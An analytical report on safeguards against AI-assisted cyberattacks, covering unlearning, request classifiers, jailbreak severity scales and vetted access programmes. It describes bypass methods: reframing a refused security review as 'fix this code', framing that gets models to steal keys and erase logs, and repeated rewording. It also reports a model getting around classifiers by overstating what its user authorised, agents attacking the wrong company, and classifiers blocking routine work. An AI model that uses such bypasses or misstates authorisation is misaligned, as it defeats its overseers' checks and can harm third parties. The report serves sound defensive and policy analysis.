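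Results were better when the model was also taught the dangerous answers, but only after a special marker that the developer leaves out when serving the public. That model refused 33 of the 166 virology questions and averaged 74.2% on ordinary subjects. Models with greater knowledge of the dangerous material refused more selectively. The method also did well when Lee and colleagues applied it to cybersecurity. But the dangerous knowledge stays in the model, so the method suits only developers who keep their models' parameters private.

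Lee and colleagues also tested RMU with open questions instead of multiple-choice ones. The model rarely refused and got 91% of the dangerous biology questions wrong, but 14% of its answers still contained details that at least one of three AI judges rated usable, down from 45% before unlearning. A model with a low exam score can therefore still give some dangerous help.

Fine-tuning easily removes refusals, and EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the study, points out in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that users can do this by accident. Refusal training is useful when a developer controls who can retrain the model, but it hides the ability to attack software rather than removing it.

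### Anthropic's attempts

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, shortly after it announced Project Glasswing. In a statement quoted by ITPro, the company said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning it tried to lower them more than the model's other abilities. It didn't describe the method.

The attempt had little effect, if any. Opus 4.6 had reproduced 73.8% of the flaws in CyberGym, and Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1% with its safeguards off. The difference is about ten flaws out of 1,507, which could easily be chance. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, also judged the two models' cyber abilities to be similar. Opus 4.7 was better at many other tasks, so the attempt may have kept its cyber skill from improving too. But its score on a web-search test fell by more than four points, so flat or falling scores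 can have other causes. A fair test would have compared Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the attempt, but Anthropic published no such comparison.

Anthropic then took a simpler approach. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, released in July, on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still became a strong coding model, more than doubling Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, a software engineering test. Its cyber skill also showed a large rise. The table gives results from the Opus 5 system card, measured with safeguards off.

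| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model at least caused a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: attempts with a complete exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find a flaw in open-source software without clues and then exploit it. Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5, so training it without cyber exercises didn't hold back that skill. The Firefox test starts with known crashes and leaves out the browser's sandbox. Opus 5 wrote far fewer complete exploits than Mythos 5, but about six times as many as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic also trained without cyber exercises. General progress alone can therefore make a model much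 better at writing exploits.

Opus 5 did even better on simulated networks. The AI Security Institute found that an early version was about as capable as Mythos 5 and completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. Network attacks can succeed through reused passwords and configuration errors, so a model can break into a weakly defended company without being the best at writing exploits.

The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may come from Mythos 5's greater general ability rather than from the decision to avoid cyber exercises. Mythos 5 is also stronger in areas such as biology research, and Anthropic attributed the hacking skill of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, to general improvements. Avoiding exercises also differs from filtering training data, because Opus 5 could still learn about exploits from the public web pages it was trained on.

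### Why biology is easier

Dangerous biological knowledge takes up a narrower body of text than dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and a model that writes business software doesn't need it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its pretraining data, which reduced the models' harmful knowledge without otherwise degrading their abilities. Lee and colleagues compared the two fields and found that harmless and hazardous material lie closer together in cybersecurity.

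A model can also rebuild missing hacking skills from what it knows about programming. Suppose a filter removed every account of how to turn a memory error into control of a program. An agent that understood how programs use memory could still crash its own copy of the program, examine what the crash had changed, alter the input and try again. It could do this thousands of times, seeing each result within seconds. Laboratory work on a biological weapon is much slower, and an experiment that fails after weeks may reveal little about what went wrong.

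The contrast has limits. Mythos-class models were good at predicting changes to a virus's outer shell without explicit training, so some biological skill can come from general ability too, and removing documents about weapons wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. Still, a prediction about a viral shell requires laboratory work before anyone can use it, unlike a working exploit.

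Fine-tuning can also weaken the effect of data filtering in biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had excluded some viral genomes from its training data. Fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the model's dual-use abilities, though nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done.

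### Which part might be removable

Skill at finding and triggering flaws is the least promising ability to train out, because a programmer's assistant needs it every day. The best candidate is the specialised skill of turning a crash into control of the program. Few customers need a model to do this, and Opus 5's results show that a model can excel at finding flaws and still fall short here. Stealth is another candidate, because ordinary work rarely requires it.

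In one possible experiment, a developer could train three versions of a model. The first would train on all the data, the second on the data minus descriptions of exploits and exercises in writing them, and the third on the data minus an equal amount of randomly chosen code. The third version would show how much performance drops just from having less training data. The developer would then switch off refusals and classifiers and test how well each version repairs real programs over long sessions, triggers known flaws, and turns those flaws into exploits.

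The skill would count as removable if the copy trained without exploit material matched the others at repairs but failed at exploits. The developer would then have to try to restore the skill, in separate attempts, by putting public exploitation guides in the prompt, letting the model practise on its own machines, and fine-tuning it on growing amounts of exploit material. If the copy caught up after reading a few guides, filtering would barely slow an attacker. If catching up took nearly as much computing power as learning the skill originally, filtering could protect even open-weight models.

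GRAM might make this cheaper by putting the exploit material in a removable module, so that one training run could supply the versions with and without it. The model would have to be large, however, because a small one would fail to write exploits with or without the module. Roland and colleagues tested models only up to 5 billion parameters, and until early 2026 even the leading models could do no more than trigger the flaws in ExploitBench. Only a developer with a frontier model could therefore run a convincing test.

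## Can a safeguard tell a defender's request from an attacker's?

Developers can't yet use training to remove a strong coding model's ability to attack software, so they screen users' requests. Screening can stop requests that honest users almost never make, such as asking the model to write ransomware, but it can't reliably distinguish a company testing its own server from an attacker testing the same server, because a request seldom includes proof of the owner's permission.

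### What a request leaves out

A penetration tester has a contract that lists the machines she may attack, but a criminal can falsely tell the model that he has one. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 told a similar lie when they posed as a security firm.

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, showed how much a model's decision to refuse can depend on the way a user introduces a request. They gave three leading models login details for a company's cloud storage and told them to download every file whose name suggested a password or key, then erase the past day's activity logs. All three refused when the introduction was openly malicious, but complied with the same orders when the introduction didn't announce a crime.

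Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. An agent can also make a false claim itself. In rare cases inside the company, Mythos 5.1 got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorised.

### Anthropic's classes of request

In April 2026, Anthropic sorted security requests to Mythos Preview into three classes. *Prohibited use* covered requests with very few innocent explanations, such as developing a computer worm, a program that spreads itself between machines. *High-risk dual use* covered work that has some legitimate uses but could cause serious harm, such as writing exploits. *Dual use* covered work that is often legitimate, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Only vetted partners could use Mythos Preview, so the classifiers monitored these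 requests without blocking them.

Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic had to decide what to block. In July 2026, it published a longer scheme with four classes.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
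| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, reading security logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

These rules allow some parts of ordinary security jobs and block others. Penetration testers can't use Fable 5 for the main part of their work, even though Anthropic accepts that it is routine. Defenders also regularly perform some of the prohibited tasks, such as evading antivirus software to test it. Anthropic prohibits these tasks because they help attackers far more than defenders. It treats taking malware apart as benign but prohibits debugging it, though both begin with working out what the code does.

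The rule on finding flaws is especially hard to apply because it depends on whether other models could find the same flaws. Someone who asks for the flaws in a file doesn't know this, and a classifier can't determine it from the request alone. A safeguard may therefore have to assess what the model has found instead of what the user asked. The threshold also changes whenever another company releases a better model.

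### Classifiers and the weaker model behind them

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes a two-stage screening system. In every conversation, a simple detector called a *probe* examines the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model reads it, and the system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because these make widespread abuse possible.

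When a safeguard blocks a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 don't get this fallback by default.

The classifiers work well when nobody tries to disguise an attack. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. That limits the risk Fable 5 adds, but Opus 4.8 can still help an attacker. An automated tester that kept retrying and splitting up its requests got Opus 4.8, with its usual safeguards, to complete 57% of a set of short, mostly simple attack tasks, compared with 5% for Fable 5.

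OpenAI can also pass requests to a weaker model. It has worked on partial answers too, which Linder and colleagues suggest as an alternative to refusing outright. A partial answer might explain a flaw and how to fix it but leave out a working exploit. An honest user still gets the stronger model's help, but safety depends on that model leaving out the dangerous part. Anthropic's fallback depends instead on the second model being too weak to add much danger.

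### The safety margin and its price

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a *safety margin*. Without one, an attacker could get a request for an exploit through by rewording it to look like a borderline question about a bug. A wide margin forces him to make the request look clearly safe, and by then he may have removed the part he needed. Anthropic set a much wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

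Anthropic said that fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions at launch. That figure includes correct blocks as well as blocks for biology, chemistry and distillation, and it averages over many people who never ask about security, so it isn't the classifiers' false-positive rate. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the news site CSO that Fable 5 passed his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's July scheme lists incident response as benign, so at least some of these blocks were mistakes by the company's own standard.

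At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier that also affected programmers, flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In July, users complained that Fable 5 had become less capable. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software developer paddo (2026) recounts that an outside tester found that the model had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

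In Anthropic's September results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, even though the two models have the same parameters. According to paddo, cyber safeguards caused the gap by interfering with tasks unrelated to security. Even a small gap matters to customers who pay for the stronger model because of its performance on hard tasks.

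Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions with Fable 5.1. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. These figures don't measure how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

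### Why most blocks can fall on honest users

Even an accurate classifier will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones if attackers are rare. Suppose users send a million security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests blocks 990 of them. Suppose it also wrongly blocks 5% of the 999,000 legitimate requests, or 49,950. Only about 2% of the 50,940 blocked requests are malicious.

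The table shows what happens when the developer cuts false flags to 0.5%, first if the share of attacks caught stays the same and then if it falls to 90%.

| Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 990 | 10 | 4,995 | 16.5% |
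| 90% | 0.5% | 900 | 100 | 4,995 | 15.3% |

Cutting false flags to a tenth lets about 45,000 more honest requests through, but five out of six blocks are still mistakes. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier could flag only about 0.1% of harmless requests, which is roughly the share of all requests that are malicious. The share of correct blocks is a poor measure on its own. In the last row, it hardly changes when the catch rate falls to 90%, even though ten times as many attacks get through.

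The same arithmetic applies to Fable 5.2's improvement. If the first classifier in the table blocked 60% fewer requests, and every request it stopped blocking was legitimate, the share of its blocks that were correct would rise only from about 2% to 5%. AI developers don't publish what share of their security requests are malicious, so the true figure could be much higher or lower than in this example.

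Two-stage screening, in which a second model checks the requests that a probe flags, can reduce false flags. If the probe wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests and the second model clears nine out of ten of those, only 0.5% of harmless requests stay flagged. The second model checks about 51,000 requests instead of a million, so the developer can use a slower and more thorough one. But any attack that the second model clears by mistake also gets through.

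How many mistakes a developer can accept depends on what happens after a safeguard blocks a request. If Opus 4.8 answers instead, an honest user gets a somewhat worse answer. The same error rate would be intolerable if each block closed the user's account or prompted a call to the police.

### "Fix this code"

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that took the model off the market for more than two weeks. The technical question was whether the researchers had extracted a dangerous ability or used the model for ordinary repairs.

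Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, read the research paper after Anthropic shared it with her. She gives her account in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

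The second request worked because a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so the user could learn from the repair what Fable 5 had refused to identify in a review.

Moussouris argues that defenders do this every day. They find a bug, fix it and test the fix, and a model that couldn't help with all three would be much less useful to them. She thinks no developer could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She also points out that the same request works on every capable model, including foreign and open-weight ones.

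Anthropic's account differs slightly from that of Moussouris, who mentions only test scripts. Anthropic says Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and produced code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them. The two may be describing the same program, since a test for a flaw and a demonstration of it can be nearly identical.

Anthropic then gave the work to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could produce the same demonstration.

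This is good evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers nothing new, but it is less informative about the technique. The researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, and weaker models could find those too. A harder test would check whether "fix this code" gets the model to reveal a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. Both accounts also come from people who wanted the government to lift the controls. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described the severity as still contested in late June, with officials stressing that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

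Anthropic responded with the classifier that later annoyed programmers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defence, and the classifier did so roughly as she expected.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

The two sides had no agreed way to say how bad the Amazon finding was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informative, to CJS-4, for critical ones (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A reviewer adds up four scores:

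- *Capability gain*: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
- *Breadth*: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- *Ease of weaponisation*: how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would be. Reviewers can raise the final level, for instance when a narrow jailbreak reveals a severe new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

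Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging program that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

On Anthropic's evidence, the "fix this code" finding would also score zero or close to it. This is partly because Anthropic measures each jailbreak against what other models can do, a method that suits the company. The method is reasonable for a single incident, since blocking one model achieves little if an attacker can switch to another. It works less well across the industry because, as all models improve, each developer could truthfully report that its own jailbreaks added little while attackers in general became much more capable.

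CNAS proposes an alternative scale for the government. Three of its criteria roughly match Anthropic's: how widely the jailbreak works, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how far the technique can spread. The fourth is depth, which distinguishes a jailbreak that gets one answer from one that keeps working throughout a conversation or a long agent task.

Safeguards that fail on a single question can still hinder a long task. The UK's AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer single forbidden questions within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get several malicious steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably get the model through a complete long task, which gives the classifiers many chances to detect misuse. In April, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many kinds of request, within six hours. The institute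 warns against using its testing times to rank models, and it had to adapt its methods to the new setting, so the comparison doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards are stronger.

Other testers had little success. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, against Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Contestants found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. However, they couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and a real attacker might be able to do both.

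A low failure rate doesn't protect against someone who keeps trying. If each rewording of a request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that recognises one version will probably recognise similar ones, but attackers also learn from each block. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and plans to update them when someone breaks through.

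### Judging the content of a request

Some mistaken blocks come from rules that ban whole topics. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, propose that developers ignore the user's stated purpose and rate what the request would actually do. Their framework has five ratings:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer supplies
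- how much the answer would improve someone's security
- how often legitimate users make such requests

Checking a program for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Looking for common security flaws contributes a little, because an attacker would still have to exploit them. If the user also asks for exploits, the model does the main technical work. If the user then tells it to search the internet for targets and run the exploits against them, the model carries out nearly the whole attack. A safeguard that blocked every request about vulnerabilities would treat the last three requests alike.

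The framework can also distinguish between requests that standard catalogues of attack techniques group together. For example, one request is to make a program start automatically when someone logs in to Windows, and another is to make one start when a Cisco network device boots. Intruders use both methods to keep their access. The experts rated the Windows request as low risk and quite common, since many ordinary programs start this way. They rated the Cisco request as riskier, rarer and much more demanding.

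Developers would still have to choose how cautious to be. The strictest of three sample policies allows only low-risk requests with at least a moderate defensive benefit. It blocks a request to review a company's settings for internet addresses and email security, because the experts rated the risk as medium. The most permissive policy allows a request to turn off security alerts for traffic to a chosen set of addresses, which a data thief might want to do.

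In the Amazon case, the framework would probably treat "fix this code" and "review the code for security issues" much alike. Both requests are common and help defenders, and both leave an attacker with work to do. Fable 5 refused one and accepted the other, which looks like the kind of inconsistency that Linder and colleagues want to remove.

Their evidence is a set of examples that experts rated by hand. They didn't build a classifier or measure how often it would be wrong. The experts sometimes disagreed, for instance about how much skill it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. Because the framework sets aside the user's purpose, it doesn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The developer instead judges whether an answer is acceptable without knowing which of them will receive it. An exploit against a hospital's servers may be unacceptable even if the person asking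 is the hospital's own tester.

### Monitoring across many requests

Linder and colleagues acknowledge that rating each request separately would miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. They cite the 2025 espionage campaign, in which individual requests could look minor but together advanced an intrusion.

A developer needs a record of earlier requests to find such patterns. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that reaches them through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic says that it won't train models on this data, that it logs all employee access, and that it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. The records also help Anthropic study new jailbreaks and find false positives.

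*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, by the business research firm Forrester, notes that consumer subscriptions already had a retention period, so the change mainly affects companies. Some companies have zero-retention contracts, under which a supplier keeps none of their data. Security teams have particular reason to want these contracts because their requests may contain source code and lists of unfixed flaws. According to Axios, Anthropic introduced an option for large customers in September 2026 that it says protects data as well as zero retention would, while still letting Anthropic police misuse.

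Records of each account's requests make it much easier to recognise an attacker among ordinary programmers. Suppose a classifier flags 0.5% of a programmer's requests and 10% of a careful attacker's, and each sends 200 requests in a month. The programmer can expect one flag and the attacker 20. If the AI developer reviews every account with at least ten flags, it will find more than 99% of such attackers, while a programmer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching ten. These figures assume that flags are independent, which they often aren't. A programmer who spends a week on a login system may trigger the same false flag every day.

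Attackers can respond by spreading their requests over several accounts, several months or several companies' models, so no single record shows the whole attack. Monitoring also fails to separate attackers from security professionals. A penetration tester writes exploits and searches networks for passwords all month, so her account may collect 20 flags as well. To tell her from a criminal, the developer has to find out who she is and whose systems she has permission to attack.

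## Can vetted access give the capability to defenders alone?

Under *vetted access*, a developer keeps strict safeguards on its public model and relaxes them for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. These checks help because a penetration tester and a criminal may send the model the same request, but the tester can also produce a passport, a business registration and a record of past work. Vetted access has given many defenders more help than the public version would, but it hasn't kept everyone else out. Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Some honest defenders also still can't get the access their work needs.

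### From open access to denial by default

Policy researchers use the term *differential access* for plans that shape access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. The access these plans allow ranges from open to closed.

At the open end, a developer *promotes access* by releasing the model widely, and may offer credits or early access to important defenders. This suits models with modest hacking skills, or models no better than the open-weight ones attackers can already download. After release, the developer has little control over how people use the model.

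A developer *manages access* to a model that poses a medium or fairly high risk by sorting users into tiers. The maker of an operating system might get a nearly unrestricted model, while a small security company could use the model to write a demonstration exploit but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the normal safeguards. Running the tiers takes a lot of work, and large companies may find the checks easier to pass.

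The most restrictive option is to *deny by default*. It is meant for models with extreme abilities, such as one that would let a criminal gang attack like an intelligence agency. A few defenders still get access, under strict checks and constant monitoring, or the developer keeps the model in-house and offers test attacks as a service. The danger is that a hostile state may build or steal a similar model while most defenders have never used one.

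The choice of who gets access also depends on how much other people rely on a defender and how safely it can handle the model. A browser maker does well on both counts. Many people rely on a water utility, but it may have nobody who can run the model or protect the account, so the company that supplies its security software may be a better recipient. Every defender given access also becomes a target for people who want the model.

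### Anthropic's programmes

Project Glasswing began close to denying access by default. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June 2026 it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says the new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access.

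Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began separately, with reduced safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Glasswing members move to the highest tier. An individual bug hunter with a paid subscription can now apply for a class of model that only about 50 organisations had in April, though with more restrictions.

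The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's two, using the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's help pages. A *red team* is a group that attacks an organisation's systems, with permission, to test them.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Identity or business registration, description of work, secure login |
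| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Also evidence of professional testing, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Identity, intended use, risk |
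| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research | Identity, intended use, risk; separate approval for the newest cyber model |

Approval relaxes only Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so those for biology stay in place. Anthropic still bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier, and its classifiers sometimes block work that a member's tier allows. It keeps members' data to look for misuse, unless an organisation already has an exemption. The programme's page does not include a membership figure.

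### OpenAI's programme and GPT-5.6-Cyber

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme now runs as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. SecurityBrief reported an earlier plan to expand it from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, but OpenAI's help pages don't state how many people have joined.

Daybreak Blue removes the outside screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself still refuses some tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test in which Blue made almost no difference on advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI offered to Red members in August, completed 95.0%.

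GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage in skill is less consistent. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on the standard version of ExploitBench and on a test of finding and reporting flaws. Red members mainly gain a model that refuses less. That can matter a great deal, because a model that stops halfway through an authorised test is of little use to the tester.

OpenAI has since tightened the conditions for its strongest models. It keeps GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards in place for the Blue tier and relaxes them only for the Red tier. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the November successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber, requires its own approval and a verified security set-up. Members of either tier must use the models for their own organisation's work, and can put them in a product for customers only through a separate partner programme.

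### One maintainer's application

Suppose a volunteer maintains a free library that thousands of programs use to open image files. Someone reports that a damaged image crashes it, and she wants to know whether an attacker could exploit the crash. Anthropic's ordinary models can review her code and help with the patch, but their classifiers may stop her from testing this.

She needs a paid plan to apply. In Anthropic's portal, she registers as an individual, describes her security work, shows a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A public page naming her as the library's maintainer would probably help, since Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently. The company aims to decide within two days, and if it turns her down, she can apply again after seven days.

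Once she has Defense Access, she can ask Mythos 5.2 to confirm the flaw. On the cheapest paid plan, she has to buy credits to use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a session that reads five million and writes half a million would cost $60. Her approval doesn't cover work for a paying client, and a fellow maintainer has to apply separately.

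It doesn't cover exploit development either. That is covered by Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. This is awkward for her because she wants to know what an attacker could do with the crash.

She could also apply for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI requires individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that is harder to steal remotely than a password. She would get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra.

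She may not need direct access to a model. In October, Anthropic (2026) introduced a service that gives open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models. She would still have to judge the results and write or approve the fixes in her spare time.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Vetting doesn't protect a model if unvetted people can reach it another way. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Fortune (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says one of them was an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company.

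The group reportedly hadn't used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published its story. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* quotes Anthropic as saying it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". The company said it had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its vendors or affected its own systems.

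Better checks on Glasswing's partners would probably not have prevented this, because the group got in through a supplier. But each new partner adds accounts that could be stolen. If every organisation had an independent 1% chance of losing control of an account in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 40% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200.

A developer can shut off stolen access more easily than a stolen copy of the model, because it can close the account. Anthropic now makes Defense Access members replace their *API keys*, the passwords that programs use to reach a model, every seven days. A thief who takes a key halfway through the week can still use it for three and a half days, which is longer than the roughly 15 hours GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to take over AISI's hardened test network. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting these keys from Defense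 Access members and require a login method that a fake website can't capture.

Members may also share access deliberately. OpenAI's terms forbid this and require customers to report suspected theft immediately. They also make most customers pay, without the usual limit on liability, when misuse of their accounts harms third parties. Such terms strongly deter a bank, but a criminal using a false identity has little reason to fear them.

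### Approved users who act badly

Even good checks admit some of the wrong people. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 100 are criminals, and the checks turn away 95% of the criminals and 10% of the honest applicants. Then 990 honest people are denied access, and five criminals still get in. That is far fewer criminals than without the checks, but those five can now use a model that refuses far fewer requests.

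The spies who posed as a security firm in 2025 only had to lie to Claude. To get Red Team Access as a small testing firm without established credentials, they would need a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about their services, and a recent client reference or test report. These requirements would stop most impostors, though a patient intelligence agency could set up a real company that met them all. A testing firm can also qualify with recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability, which is better evidence of skill than of honesty.

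According to an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, Anthropic tries to account for some of these risks by considering whether someone could pass on the capability or a government could compel a member to provide access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

OpenAI accepts that its checks won't prevent all misuse, and both it and Anthropic monitor members after approving them. A penetration tester's ordinary requests look like attacks, so the clearest sign of misuse would be an attack on a machine outside the tester's contract. But Anthropic's published application requirements don't include a list of the machines each contract covers. In-house red teams only have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

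Vetting a person also doesn't vet the agent that person uses. An honest tester's agent could attack the wrong company, as Anthropic's models did during tests. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase this risk. It encourages Daybreak members to use a setting that reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them, and it trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits researchers set.

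### Defenders who can't get in

Independent researchers who write exploits for a living face the clearest barrier, because neither company accepts individual applications for its red-team tier. Small businesses can face less obvious barriers. In *Cyber blocks*, an undated post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security apps complained that Opus 4.8 refused most prompts. Anthropic had told the developer to apply through Cursor, which had no application process yet and planned to serve large customers first. Anthropic now accepts applications through participating outside platforms.

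Defenders outside the US depend partly on US government decisions. When Mythos 5 became available again after the June export controls, a set of US organisations got it first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad. The US government also helps review every new applicant for Specialized Access.

Anthropic's answer is to share Claude Mythos 5's results more widely than the model itself. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer the model directly. Claude Security customers can have Mythos scan a codebase and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't tell it to write an exploit. Security companies are building Mythos into their own products in the same way, which could help a hospital or school that would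 never apply for access itself.

This reduces the risk without removing it, because a detailed list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends the scans for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source library into a private folder. A service that returns only patches has a similar problem, since each patch points to the flaw it repairs.

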